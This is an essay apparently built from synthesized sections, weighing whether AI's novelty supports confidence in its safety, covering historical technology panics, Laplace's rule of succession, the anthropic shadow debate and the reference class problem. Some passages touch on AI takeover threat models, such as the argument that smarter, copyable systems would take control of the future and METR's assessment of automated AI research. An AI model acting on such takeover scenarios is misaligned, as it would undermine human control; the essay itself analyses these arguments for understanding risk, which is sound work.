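# Unprecedented technological change and confidence in AI safety

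## One premise and four conclusions

Technology has changed faster in modern times than in any earlier period, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now among the fastest-changing technologies. People who disagree about whether AI is safe mostly accept this, but they draw different conclusions from it. Some expect society to absorb AI as it absorbed steam engines and aircraft. Others think AI is dangerous because nothing like it has existed before. A third view is that neither conclusion follows from newness alone. A fourth is that people should handle an unfamiliar technology carefully even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

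The economist Tyler Cowen compared AI with fire and the printing press in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He said the press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but also contributed to the Wars of Religion and helped spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen would still choose a world with the press, and he thought society should "take the plunge" with AI as well.

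Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed with much of this in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*. He thinks the printing press was good, along with almost every other invention of the past ten thousand years. But he doesn't think this record applies to AI, because earlier inventions were tools and he expects AI to become an intelligence stronger and faster than our own.

People who disagree about AI often accept the same facts but draw different conclusions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun relies on the premise that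 countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy starts from the premise that an existential risk allows no second chance.

Across all topics, 76% of the conclusions needed at least one premise that the speaker never stated. About a third of the causal premises were unstated, compared with less than a tenth of the factual ones. One podcast's guests are hardly a representative sample, but the finding is a reason to write down the missing premises.

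### The four arguments in full

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt three arguments common in the press as numbered premises, without claiming that any particular person held the whole of any one argument. They also complain that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. A catastrophe here means harm so large that society could not recover and learn from the mistake. That includes human extinction and a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

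The four arguments below are reconstructions of the same sort. Italics mark the premise on which each conclusion most depends.

The argument from the record:

1. Unprecedented technologies have appeared many times before.
2. None of them caused a catastrophe.
3. *AI resembles them in whatever kept them from causing one.*
4. So AI probably will not cause a catastrophe.

The first two premises are about history, and even people who are alarmed about AI tend to accept most of that history. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a version of this argument that starts from the fact that humanity has never gone extinct and concludes that any estimate of the threat from technology should begin at zero. Another version uses earlier AI models in place of earlier technologies: the last model did no great harm, so the next one probably won't either.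 Both versions depend on the third premise, which people seldom state.

The argument from novelty to danger:

1. Nothing like this AI system has existed before.
2. *Things without precedent are usually dangerous.*
3. So this system is probably dangerous.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes close to this position. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reports a speech in which Harari called AI fundamentally different from every earlier invention. Harari compared it to an alien species due to arrive in five years. He conceded that people had raised similar alarms about steam engines and airplanes, and that things had turned out fine.

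The second premise is hard to believe when stated baldly, and people who seem to rely on it often mean something else. Mowshowitz, for example, argues that anything more intelligent than people, faster than people and easy to copy will by default take control of the future. His claim is about how such a system would behave, and it would be just as worrying if such systems had existed before.

The neutrality of novelty:

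1. This AI system is without precedent.
2. *Harmless technologies were once as new as harmful ones, so newness does not help to tell them apart.*
3. So newness by itself is evidence neither of safety nor of danger.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make points relevant to both halves of the conclusion. They point out that aircraft crash and industrial systems malfunction, so the fact that AI can fail does not make it an exceptional threat. They also hold that institutions' success in adapting to past technologies does not show that the safeguards around AI will be adequate. The second premise is again the weak point, because some kinds of newness may well be associated with danger, for instance if an unfamiliar machine has had less testing than a familiar one.

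The argument for caution:

1. AI systems have capabilities with which nobody has much experience.
2. Nobody has shown that these capabilities are dangerous, or that they are safe.
3. *Where a mistake might be impossible to undo, careful handling is worth its cost even before anyone has shown danger.*
4. So people should handle these capabilities carefully.

This conclusion is about what to do, so it is compatible with any of the other three. International law has a similar idea, the precautionary principle, which began in environmental protection and later spread to public health and potentially dangerous technologies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) places AI among the activities where scientists disagree about whether a threat exists, and argues that the principle could in theory still require regulation. Cowen wants AI to go ahead, but he also supports work on alignment, the effort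 to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of that work. He would dispute how much caution the third premise can justify, since delay has drawbacks too.

### Three senses of "unprecedented"

A technology can be unprecedented in its pace, in the size of its effects, or in kind, and none of these implies the others.

Pace is the easiest to measure. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares AI's fall in price with those of earlier technologies, including DNA sequencing, computing, batteries and electricity. Sequencing had the fastest fall of the earlier technologies. The cost of reaching a given score on a set of AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year, which is four times as fast as sequencing. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later,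 it cost 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye warn that their figures are not exact and that test scores are an imperfect stand-in for what AI costs in the market.

The models' abilities have also changed quickly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code long. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

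The printing press brought change of unprecedented size, but slowly. Mowshowitz observes that most Europeans could have lived out their lives between 1440 and the Reformation and hardly noticed it.

AI is forecast to have effects of unprecedented size, but it has not had them yet. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labor raises economic growth by a factor of ten or more, for example from 2% a year to 20%. In May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, according to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), an essay on whether AI is a "normal" technology.

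A technology is unprecedented in kind if it does something that no earlier technology did at all. Nuclear weapons were new in this way, because no earlier weapon could threaten the survival of the species. Harari makes the same type of claim about AI, which he calls the first tool that can make decisions by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he wrote that the printing press could copy the Bible but could not write new commentaries on it.

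This is the most disputed of the three senses. Sienicki and Sienicki reply that automated planning, adaptive control and learning from feedback all have long histories. Even a thermostat responds to its surroundings without anyone telling it to. They find AI distinctive because one system can combine planning, tool use and action across a very wide range of tasks. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* goes further and denies that the threat itself is new in the sense that matters. Agriculture destroyed whole hunter-gatherer cultures, which was the end of the world for the people in them.

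A technology that improves itself may be a better candidate for something new in kind. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. As of late 2026, AI does not seem fully able to improve itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

People can easily slip from one sense of "unprecedented" to another. For example, someone can show that AI is getting cheaper at a record rate and then reason as though this made it a new kind of thing. Harari uses two senses but keeps them separate, saying that AI is different in kind and also that its pace leaves people too little time to adapt.

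### What confidence in AI safety means

To be confident that an AI system is safe, a person needs both a low probability that it will cause a catastrophe and good grounds for that probability.

People can have the first without the second. Scott Alexander gives an example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten. When the new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, some doctors searched the literature, found no study of whether it could spread from person to person, and told the public to relax because there was no evidence that it could. They based their low estimate only on the absence of research. The estimate was wrong, but it would have been badly founded even if the virus had never spread.

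A risk can also be well understood and still be high. If an airline had crashed on a thousand of its ten thousand flights, passengers would have excellent grounds for putting the chance of a crash at one in ten, but they would not be safe. Mowshowitz says he would refuse to board a plane that he was 90% sure would land.

METR's judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2 is a useful case because METR reported the evidence behind its estimate. METR had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, including questionnaire answers and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off. METR refers readers to a later assessment, which drew on much more internal information, for a broader view. A reader can accept "unlikely" as a fair summary of this evidence and still want better evidence.

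The grounds for confidence can also weaken over time. Later that month, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. If that continues, a reassuring estimate will rest on less evidence than before, even if the number stays the same.

### Some terms from probability

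Suppose that 8 in every 100 cars of a certain model and age break down within a year. That frequency is the base rate, and the group of cars is the reference class. Insurers' actuarial tables are collections of base rates. Alexander uses a base rate when he doubts that an untested drug cures cancer, because most things don't. The choice of reference class matters, because cars of the same model that have been driven on salted roads in winter may break down more often.

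A buyer who relies only on the 8% figure is taking the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out. A mechanic takes the inside view by inspecting the engine and reasoning from its condition.

The 8% is also the buyer's prior, the probability before new evidence comes in. Suppose the mechanic finds an oil leak, and that such leaks occur in 60% of the cars that go on to break down and in 15% of the rest. Out of 1,000 cars, 80 will break down, and 48 of those have the leak. The other 920 will not break down, and 138 of those have it. So 48 of the 186 leaking cars will break down, which makes the buyer's posterior, the probability after the evidence, about 26%.

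If the mechanic adds that the car is red, you have no more reason to expect a breakdown, since red paint is as common among cars that break down as among those that don't. According to the neutrality of novelty, newness is likewise no evidence of danger, but according to the argument from novelty to danger, it is evidence of danger, just as the leak is evidence that the car will break down.

Now suppose the seller says that the car has never broken down, and the buyer lowers her estimate from 8% to 4%. Then she learns that he has owned it for only a week. His assurance is now almost no evidence, so she goes back to about 8%. She has no reason to go higher, because his short ownership is no sign of a bad engine. Likewise, an argument that something is safe can fail without giving us any reason to think it is dangerous, and the reverse is also true.

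This applies to the argument from the record. Refuting it removes a reason for confidence in AI but does not provide a reason to expect a catastrophe. The buyer could return to the 8% figure, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI because people disagree about the reference class.

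## Earlier technologies were feared and did not end in catastrophe

People make the argument from the record in two ways. The false-alarm version is that people feared earlier inventions that turned out to be safe, so the present fear of AI is probably a mistake too. The clean-record version is that no major invention has destroyed humanity, so the next one probably won't either. You can accept one and reject the other. For example, railways would support the clean-record version even if nobody had ever worried about them, because that version doesn't depend on past fears.

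In conversation, people tend not to separate the two. Explaining at the DealBook Summit why she does not worry about extinction from AI, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected trains, electricity and other new technologies to end the world. Yann LeCun made a similar case in a public debate, citing Socrates' complaint that writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church's hostility to the printing press, and an old belief that passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometers an hour.

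### What people feared

Some Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain, so that an outwardly healthy passenger might turn violent during a journey. The press spread stories of railway madmen, and by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. The doctors' theory was wrong, and it is a fair example of experts fearing a machine without good reason. But they feared for the passengers, and nobody seems to have suggested a way for trains to end civilization.

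The fear of electricity was partly correct. New York in the 1880s had a tangle of overhead wires, and several people died from touching them. In 1889 a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, touched what should have been a low-voltage line and died instantly, and his body smoldered in the wires for most of an hour. New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their cables. Meanwhile, Thomas Edison was staging public electrocutions of animals to turn people against alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse sold. Edison seems to have believed alternating current was dangerous, but he also stood to gain if the public feared it.

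Nuclear power frightened the public more than it frightened most experts, and scientists have generally tried to persuade people that it is less dangerous than they think. Reactors have still caused several local disasters, and it is hard to know how many more there would have been under lighter regulation. As with trains, nobody seems to have credibly claimed that a civilian reactor could destroy the world. Nuclear weapons are different because they could still cause the catastrophe people fear.

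The Y2K bug, the favorite example of sceptics about AI risk, may be the one that supports their case least. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers could treat 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail. January 1, 2000 passed with little trouble. By then programmers had been working on the problem for more than a decade, governments had spent billions, and a United Nations center had tracked each country's progress. Russia and the United States had cooperated so that a glitch in a missile warning system would not start a war. Governments were fairly confident beforehand because the repair was tedious but well understood. Some countries that did much less also had few failures, so people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

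When people act on a warning, a good outcome is poor evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose engineers predict a flood, the town builds a levee, and the streets stay dry. That outcome depends on both the river and the levee, so the town would be wrong to conclude that floods are nothing to worry about and stop maintaining the levee. Y2K shows only that a fault everyone knew how to fix did little harm after a great many people spent years fixing it.

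*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, gives a better list of false alarms, and its history contradicts Guo's. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilization during the Industrial Revolution, or when trains and electric light entered city life from the 1860s. The closest thing was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out, which the public barely noticed. He dates the popular fear to the end of the First World War. Since then people have expected civilization to end through bombing, nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI, but it hasn't.

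These fears are at least comparable in scale to fears about AI, but they were not all wrong in the same way. Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s looks like a plain false alarm. The British politician Stanley Baldwin foresaw the right kind of harm but overestimated its extent when he warned that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. Bombers did burn whole cities in that war, but by Landau-Taylor's estimate the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War.

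Pollution is more like Y2K, in that people acted to prevent the harm. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed prophecies, but he also explains that most wealthy countries made industry clean up during the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nuclear war between the superpowers has never happened, so nobody knows whether civilization would survive it.

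Landau-Taylor thinks the public has a large appetite for stories of technological doom, and that people should therefore insist on a complete argument before believing one. He does not think the trend settles any particular case, and he says each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

### Why the same fears return

A list of mistaken fears is more persuasive with an explanation of why people keep making the mistake. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben offers one for fears about children and new media, beginning with the radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston published a study of several hundred children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Today many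 parents would be glad if their children listened to radio plays instead of using their phones.

Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology spreads quickly, and people connect it with whatever social problem is worrying them. Politicians then take up the cause, which makes them look like protectors of children, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory from the last panic to build on, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the technology harms children as a whole. Their results come too slowly to guide policy. Eventually attention moves to a newer technology, and the cycle restarts.

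In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Aggression among young people continued, and later generations blamed it on video games, song lyrics and YouTube. Eighteenth-century critics had similarly accused novels of causing reading addiction and reckless behavior.

*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, finds that people who call for restrictions on new media predictably begin by treating the unfamiliar as dangerous in itself. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade, as earlier privacy scares about portable cameras did.

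The false-alarm version of the argument is strongest if novelty and rapid spread are enough to cause a panic, because people will then panic about harmless technologies as readily as harmful ones. If they panic about 90% of each, a panic doesn't change the probability of harm. If they instead panic about 90% of harmful technologies and 60% of harmless ones, a panic multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.5.

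But that is a reason to ignore the panic, and ignoring it gives you no reason to think the technology is safer than you did before you heard about the panic. A panic would be reassuring only if panics were more common about harmless technologies than about harmful ones, and Orben does not argue that they are.

Her account also makes it hard to count the old panics as false alarms. She writes that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases, and that people moved on to the next technology instead. A fear can therefore disappear without anyone having found out whether it was justified. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) call the evidence on social media's effects inconclusive in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, which Orben co-wrote. Observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting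 or no effects, so nobody can yet call the current panic about social media a false alarm.

Orben herself says it is just a matter of time until someone invents a harmful technology. Five years after her paper on panics, she and J. Nathan Matias argued that science has fallen behind the pace of technology. According to the University of Cambridge, they say companies release products before looking for harms, then use the lack of hard evidence to resist regulation. Slow research, which lets unfounded fears persist, can therefore also shield a harmful product from regulation.

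The fear of AI differs from the fear of radio in who expresses it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) compares it with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account of moral panics, in which outsiders such as politicians condemn a group as a threat to society's values. The paper finds that the main people warning of an AI catastrophe are instead the chief executives, scientists and investors of the leading AI companies. It treats their alarm as marketing, because warning that a product could destroy civilization implies that the product is powerful.

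That may correctly describe some executives' motives, but it would not make their warnings false. Warning that your own product is dangerous would also be an unusual way to sell it. Edison tried to frighten people about his competitor's current while insisting that his own was safe, and tobacco companies spent decades concealing research on the harms of cigarettes.

### What a chosen example is worth

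People have also underestimated the dangers of some technologies. Cigarettes killed a great many smokers before most people took the risk seriously, and leaded gasoline poisoned large numbers of children. Neither was a catastrophe in the sense of harm from which society cannot recover, so neither contradicts the claim that earlier technologies did not end in catastrophe. But both weaken the argument that fears of new technology are usually false alarms, which assumes that people mainly overestimate danger.

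Scott Alexander makes this objection at length in reply to the popular argument that AI will be fine because people once wrongly thought coffee was dangerous. He parodies it by arguing that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He is so puzzled that intelligent people use the coffee argument that he tries several ways of making sense of it.

A speaker may tell the story to show that alarm can be mistaken. It does show that, but it refutes only the few people who are completely certain of disaster. The speaker may instead want to remind listeners of many similar cases, such as the fears about marijuana and violent video games, but would then need to show that unnecessary alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander says that nobody has counted the two, and suspects it may be impossible. It would certainly be difficult, because someone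 would have to decide what counts as an alarm, how many people have to share it, and how long to wait before calling it false.

He also considers whether the coffee example might be one small piece of evidence among many, as good tanks are one small reason to expect an army to win. That depends on how the speaker found the example. Suppose there have been 100 alarms about technology, and you don't know whether 90 of them were false or only 10. If someone picks one at random and it was false, you learn a lot, because that result is nine times as likely if 90 were false. But if someone searches for a false alarm and finds one, you learn nothing, because the search would have succeeded in either case.

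The fear of coffee may have been partly justified. Rulers worried that coffeehouses would foster revolution, and Alexander points out that people did organize in them before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

Alexander then admits that he had accepted a similar argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it. Russell uses this as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. Alexander at first thought this a neat and useful point. But put unkindly, the argument is that because one thing people called impossible was possible, superintelligence is possible too. Perpetual motion machines are a counterexample, since people correctly called them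 impossible.

Alexander never fully works out why either story is persuasive. I would not raise any probabilities because of them, but both have a narrow use. The coffee story is a fair reply to the claim that widespread alarm proves danger, and the Rutherford story to the claim that an eminent scientist's dismissal proves safety.

People who list technologies that were once feared tend to pick favorable cases, even without trying to. Writing, printing, trains and computers come easily to mind because we still use them, and we still use them partly because they turned out to be safe enough. People who warned against carrying passengers in airships were right, but airships have vanished from everyday life, as have various pesticides and food additives, so a list drawn from the technologies around us leaves them out. A fairer test would take every technology that newspapers warned about in,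 say, 1900 and trace what became of each.

### A hundred inventions without a catastrophe

The clean-record version of the argument avoids most of this trouble because it doesn't depend on who feared what. It only requires counting major inventions and how many of them ended in catastrophe. None have so far, and the question is what that record implies about the next one.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for such problems, the rule of succession. Suppose each invention has the same unknown chance of causing a catastrophe, and that before looking at history you consider every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* inventions without a catastrophe, the probability that the next invention causes one is 1/(*n* + 2).

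If the chance that an invention causes a catastrophe is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, then every possible total of catastrophes is equally likely too. For 100 inventions there are 101 possible totals, from 0 to 100, so the probability of no catastrophes is 1/101. For 101 inventions it is 1/102. Given that the first 100 were harmless, the probability that the next is harmless too is therefore 1/102 divided by 1/101, or 101/102. The probability that it causes a catastrophe is the remaining 1/102, about 1%. By the same method, the probability of at least one catastrophe in the next ten inventions is 10/111, about 9%.

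Statisticians can also set an upper bound on the chance that an invention causes a catastrophe without assuming anything about that chance beforehand. If each invention had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of 100 harmless ones in a row would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore roughly 3%, because if the true chance were any higher, a record like ours would occur less than one time in twenty.

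All these figures depend on how many inventions there have been, and nobody has an official list.

| Inventions so far, none catastrophic | Chance that the next one is | Chance of at least one in the next ten | 95% upper bound for a single invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 32% | 14% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |

The answer depends on whether the steam engine counts as one invention or each major improvement to it counts separately. It also depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on chances near 0 and near 100%, and it cuts the 1% figure to about 0.5%. Both priors ignore everything people know about how inventions work. That knowledge is enough to conclude that a bicycle will not end civilization, even without a long record of harmless bicycles.

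The calculation also treats every past case as settled. That is reasonable for the printing press. Nuclear weapons have caused no catastrophe in about eighty years, but they still exist, so it is too early to count them as harmless.

The most important assumption is exchangeability, which means that past and future cases are alike enough for their order not to matter. If exactly one of 101 inventions causes a catastrophe and the cases are exchangeable, someone who has to bet on either the fifth or the last should not care which. Most people would care, because the fifth invention might be the plow, and it is difficult to see how a plow could destroy humanity.

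Even Landau-Taylor, a sceptic about technological doom, accepts in the Palladium essay that technology becomes more destructive over time, and says that we are surely closer to being able to destroy civilization than people were in 1918. If so, early inventions are weak evidence about later ones. Suppose only five inventions so far have had the power to cause a catastrophe. The rule of succession then gives a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, that the next such invention will cause one. This estimate is no more reliable than the 1%, since I made up the five and people disagree about which past technologies AI resembles. But the history is the same in both calculations, and leaving out the ninety-five harmless inventions raises the estimate from 1% to 14%.

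The conclusion is weak even if you grant every assumption. A 1% chance of an unrecoverable disaster is low enough to say that a new invention probably won't cause one, but far too high to call the invention safe. By itself, a record of 100 inventions without such a disaster cannot support much more confidence than this. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a million needs another reason, presumably something about how AI works.

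### Survivors always find a clean record

There is a further objection to inferring safety from the fact that no earlier invention killed everybody. If one had, nobody would be here to notice, so anyone looking back over history will find that their own species survived, however dangerous that history was.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem for cosmic disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They warned that the Earth's long survival gives a "false sense of security", because observers can only exist in places that have escaped destruction. To avoid this bias, they used the ages of planets. If such disasters were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before destruction was likely. From the Earth's fairly late formation, they calculated that a disaster of this sort strikes at most about once in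 a billion years. Their figure covers only disasters from outside, so it is not direct evidence that inventions are safe.

In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2007) calculated how large the distortion could be. He imagined a single possible disaster, such as a giant volcanic eruption, that happens in some period with probability *P*. If it happens, humanity survives with probability *Q*. For people alive afterwards, the probability that the disaster happened in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*).

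Ćirković set the probability of an eruption, *P*, at 0.5 and the probability that people survive one, *Q*, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets, the volcano stays quiet on 500 and everyone lives. It erupts on the other 500, and people survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with living observers, of which 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of an eruption was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković called this ratio the overconfidence parameter, and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. He concluded that past experience is useless for predicting a disaster that nobody could survive. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) and argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have prevented their own existence.

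If they are right, this seriously weakens the clean-record version, because the hundred harmless inventions would be no evidence about extinction. A person who began with Laplace's prior would still have to give the next invention a 50% chance of killing everyone. That is hard to believe about any ordinary invention, which may be a reason to suspect a mistake in their argument.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks it has. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts the 9% but denies that survivors should correct for it. He agrees that, among survivors, the historical frequency of potentially fatal events will be lower than the true rate. But survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, because people are more likely to survive where disasters are rare. He shows that the two effects cancel, so survivors can use the historical frequency as their estimate of the true rate.

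You can check this by adding 1,000 calm planets, where the chance of an eruption is 10%, to the example's 1,000 violent planets, where it is 50%. The chance of surviving an eruption is 10% on both kinds of planet.

| | Violent planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

If you are alive and geologists find no trace of an eruption, you are on one of 1,400 planets, 500 of which are violent, so the probability that yours is violent is 36%. If they do find an eruption, you are on one of 60 planets, 50 of which are violent, and the probability is 83%.

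Someone who knows whether a planet's volcano erupted, but not whether anyone survived, reaches the same probabilities as a survivor. If there was no eruption, 500 of 1,400 planets are violent, or 36%. If there was an eruption, 500 of 600 are violent, or 83%. In general, if there have been *k* eruptions, the probability that none was fatal is *Q* to the power *k*, whatever the value of *P*. So once you know *k*, you learn nothing more about *P* from the fact that everyone survived.

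Thomas considers this mistake a form of base-rate neglect. Survivors find eruptions in 9% of violent planets' histories and only 1% of calm planets' histories, so an eruption is stronger evidence of a violent planet for them than for an outsider. But they should have started out more confident that their planet was calm, since 910 calm planets have survivors and only 550 violent ones do. Counting the first effect and ignoring the second produces an anthropic shadow.

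Thomas argues that if an outside observer can treat the Earth's long survival as a sign of low risk, the survivors can too. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations without a fatal eruption, and Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where nobody was ever in danger. Only Jill could have found the Earth lifeless, but they have the same geological evidence and the same knowledge of how volcanoes work. The one difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should bear on how often volcanoes erupt.

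Ordinary survivorship bias is different because the sample is selected for having survived. In another of Thomas's examples, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet, since he could have found ten such people even if it were bad for the heart. He would have learned a lot if he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100. People who defend technology with stories about coffee and trains choose their examples the same way David chose the centenarians. Thomas argues that our own survival need not be like that, because nobody searched the universe for a surviving species and picked ours.

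Toby Crisford had reached much the same conclusion earlier in a forum post, *against anthropic shadow*. In his example, you play Russian roulette with one of two guns, picked at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. If you pull the trigger and survive, your survival is evidence that you have the safer gun, which is a reason to keep it for a second round. Players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, and players who switch survive both about one time in 1,000.

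### What remains in dispute

Thomas expects people to challenge his assumption that Jill should match her beliefs about eruptions to the known chances in the usual way, even though eruptions affect how many people ever live. Some theories of anthropic reasoning, the study of what we can infer from our own existence, make this assumption difficult to defend. Suppose you have forgotten who you are, and the world contains either 10 people or 100. Learning that you are one particular person favors the smaller world by a factor of ten, because your chance of being that person was one in ten there and one in a hundred in the larger world. This kind of reasoning leads to the doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. Thomas prefers to keep ordinary reasoning about chances and accept whatever that implies about cases of forgotten identity.

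In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum thread named after the paper, Rose (2024) was more than 80% confident of eventually agreeing with the whole paper. Several readers tried to defend the anthropic shadow. Will Howard proposed a game of drawing balls from a jar in which he thought survivors should not trust their clean record. He then simulated it, found that trusting the record was the best strategy, and withdrew the objection. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that if there are many inhabited planets, one theory of anthropic reasoning gives survivors a slightly higher estimate of the danger than its main rival does (about 39% versus 36% in his example). Another reader, Trammell, replied that the gap came from the doomsday argument, and Finnveden found this convincing.

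One narrow possibility remained at the end of the thread. The shadow may return if there are many inhabited planets and you reason as though you were a random member of a very particular group, such as all observers living at the same stage of their planet's history. Crisford had found the same possibility and thought the choice of group was arbitrary. Trammell did not know of anyone who had argued for it. Alexander was less dismissive because he thought anthropic reasoning was full of equally strange assumptions.

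Before Thomas's paper appeared, Alexey Turchin and two anonymous coauthors drew a more worrying conclusion from the shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022). They thought the shadow shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves millions of years. They were concerned that a natural disaster might be long overdue, so that an unexpectedly small human action could set it off. If the shadow is an error, this worry loses its main support.

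I find Thomas more convincing, mainly because the cancellation is simple arithmetic and the ways around it require a group that nobody has given a good reason to choose. If he is right, observer selection is no reason to discard the clean record, and the 1% figure is as reliable as the assumption that past and future inventions are alike. If he is wrong, the record loses its value as evidence about extinction, but not about everything else. People could live through a permanent collapse of civilization and remember it, so the absence of one in our past would still be some evidence about the risk of collapse. Close calls, such as false alarms in nuclear warning systems, would also remain useful evidence because survivors can find and count them.

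## Which past technologies AI should be compared with

AI looks fairly safe compared with a hundred major inventions, but comparing it with another group of past cases can give a very different estimate of its risk. The philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that you can classify any event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification.

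The nineteenth-century logician John Venn wrote about a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Suppose that 85% of fifty-year-old Englishmen live another ten years, but only 20% of people with tuberculosis do. The man belongs to both groups. You could look instead at fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, but you would have fewer records to go on, and each further detail would leave fewer still, until the group contained only him and had no track record.

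Hájek argues that most other theories of probability have this problem too, not just those that define probability as a frequency. If probability is a degree of belief, you can avoid the problem by allowing any beliefs that are consistent with each other, but then probability is no guide to what to believe about the man's health. To provide that guidance, a theory has to specify which facts about him matter.

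Hájek's partial solution is to make every probability conditional. The man has one chance of living ten years given that he is fifty and another given that he has consumption, and neither is *the* probability. This removes the contradiction, but the practical problem remains, as Hájek concedes, since an insurer still has to charge the man a single price.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, as an insurer does. They can't solve it for an individual case, such as the arrival of very capable AI.

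### Inventions and successor species

The base rate for human extinction from AI depends on what AI is compared with, as an example from Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten illustrates. Someone who counts the hundred or so big inventions since people began farming, all of which humanity survived, would put the rate at about 0%. Alexander counters that a sapient species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when australopithecus gave rise to *Homo habilis*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which would make the rate about 100%.

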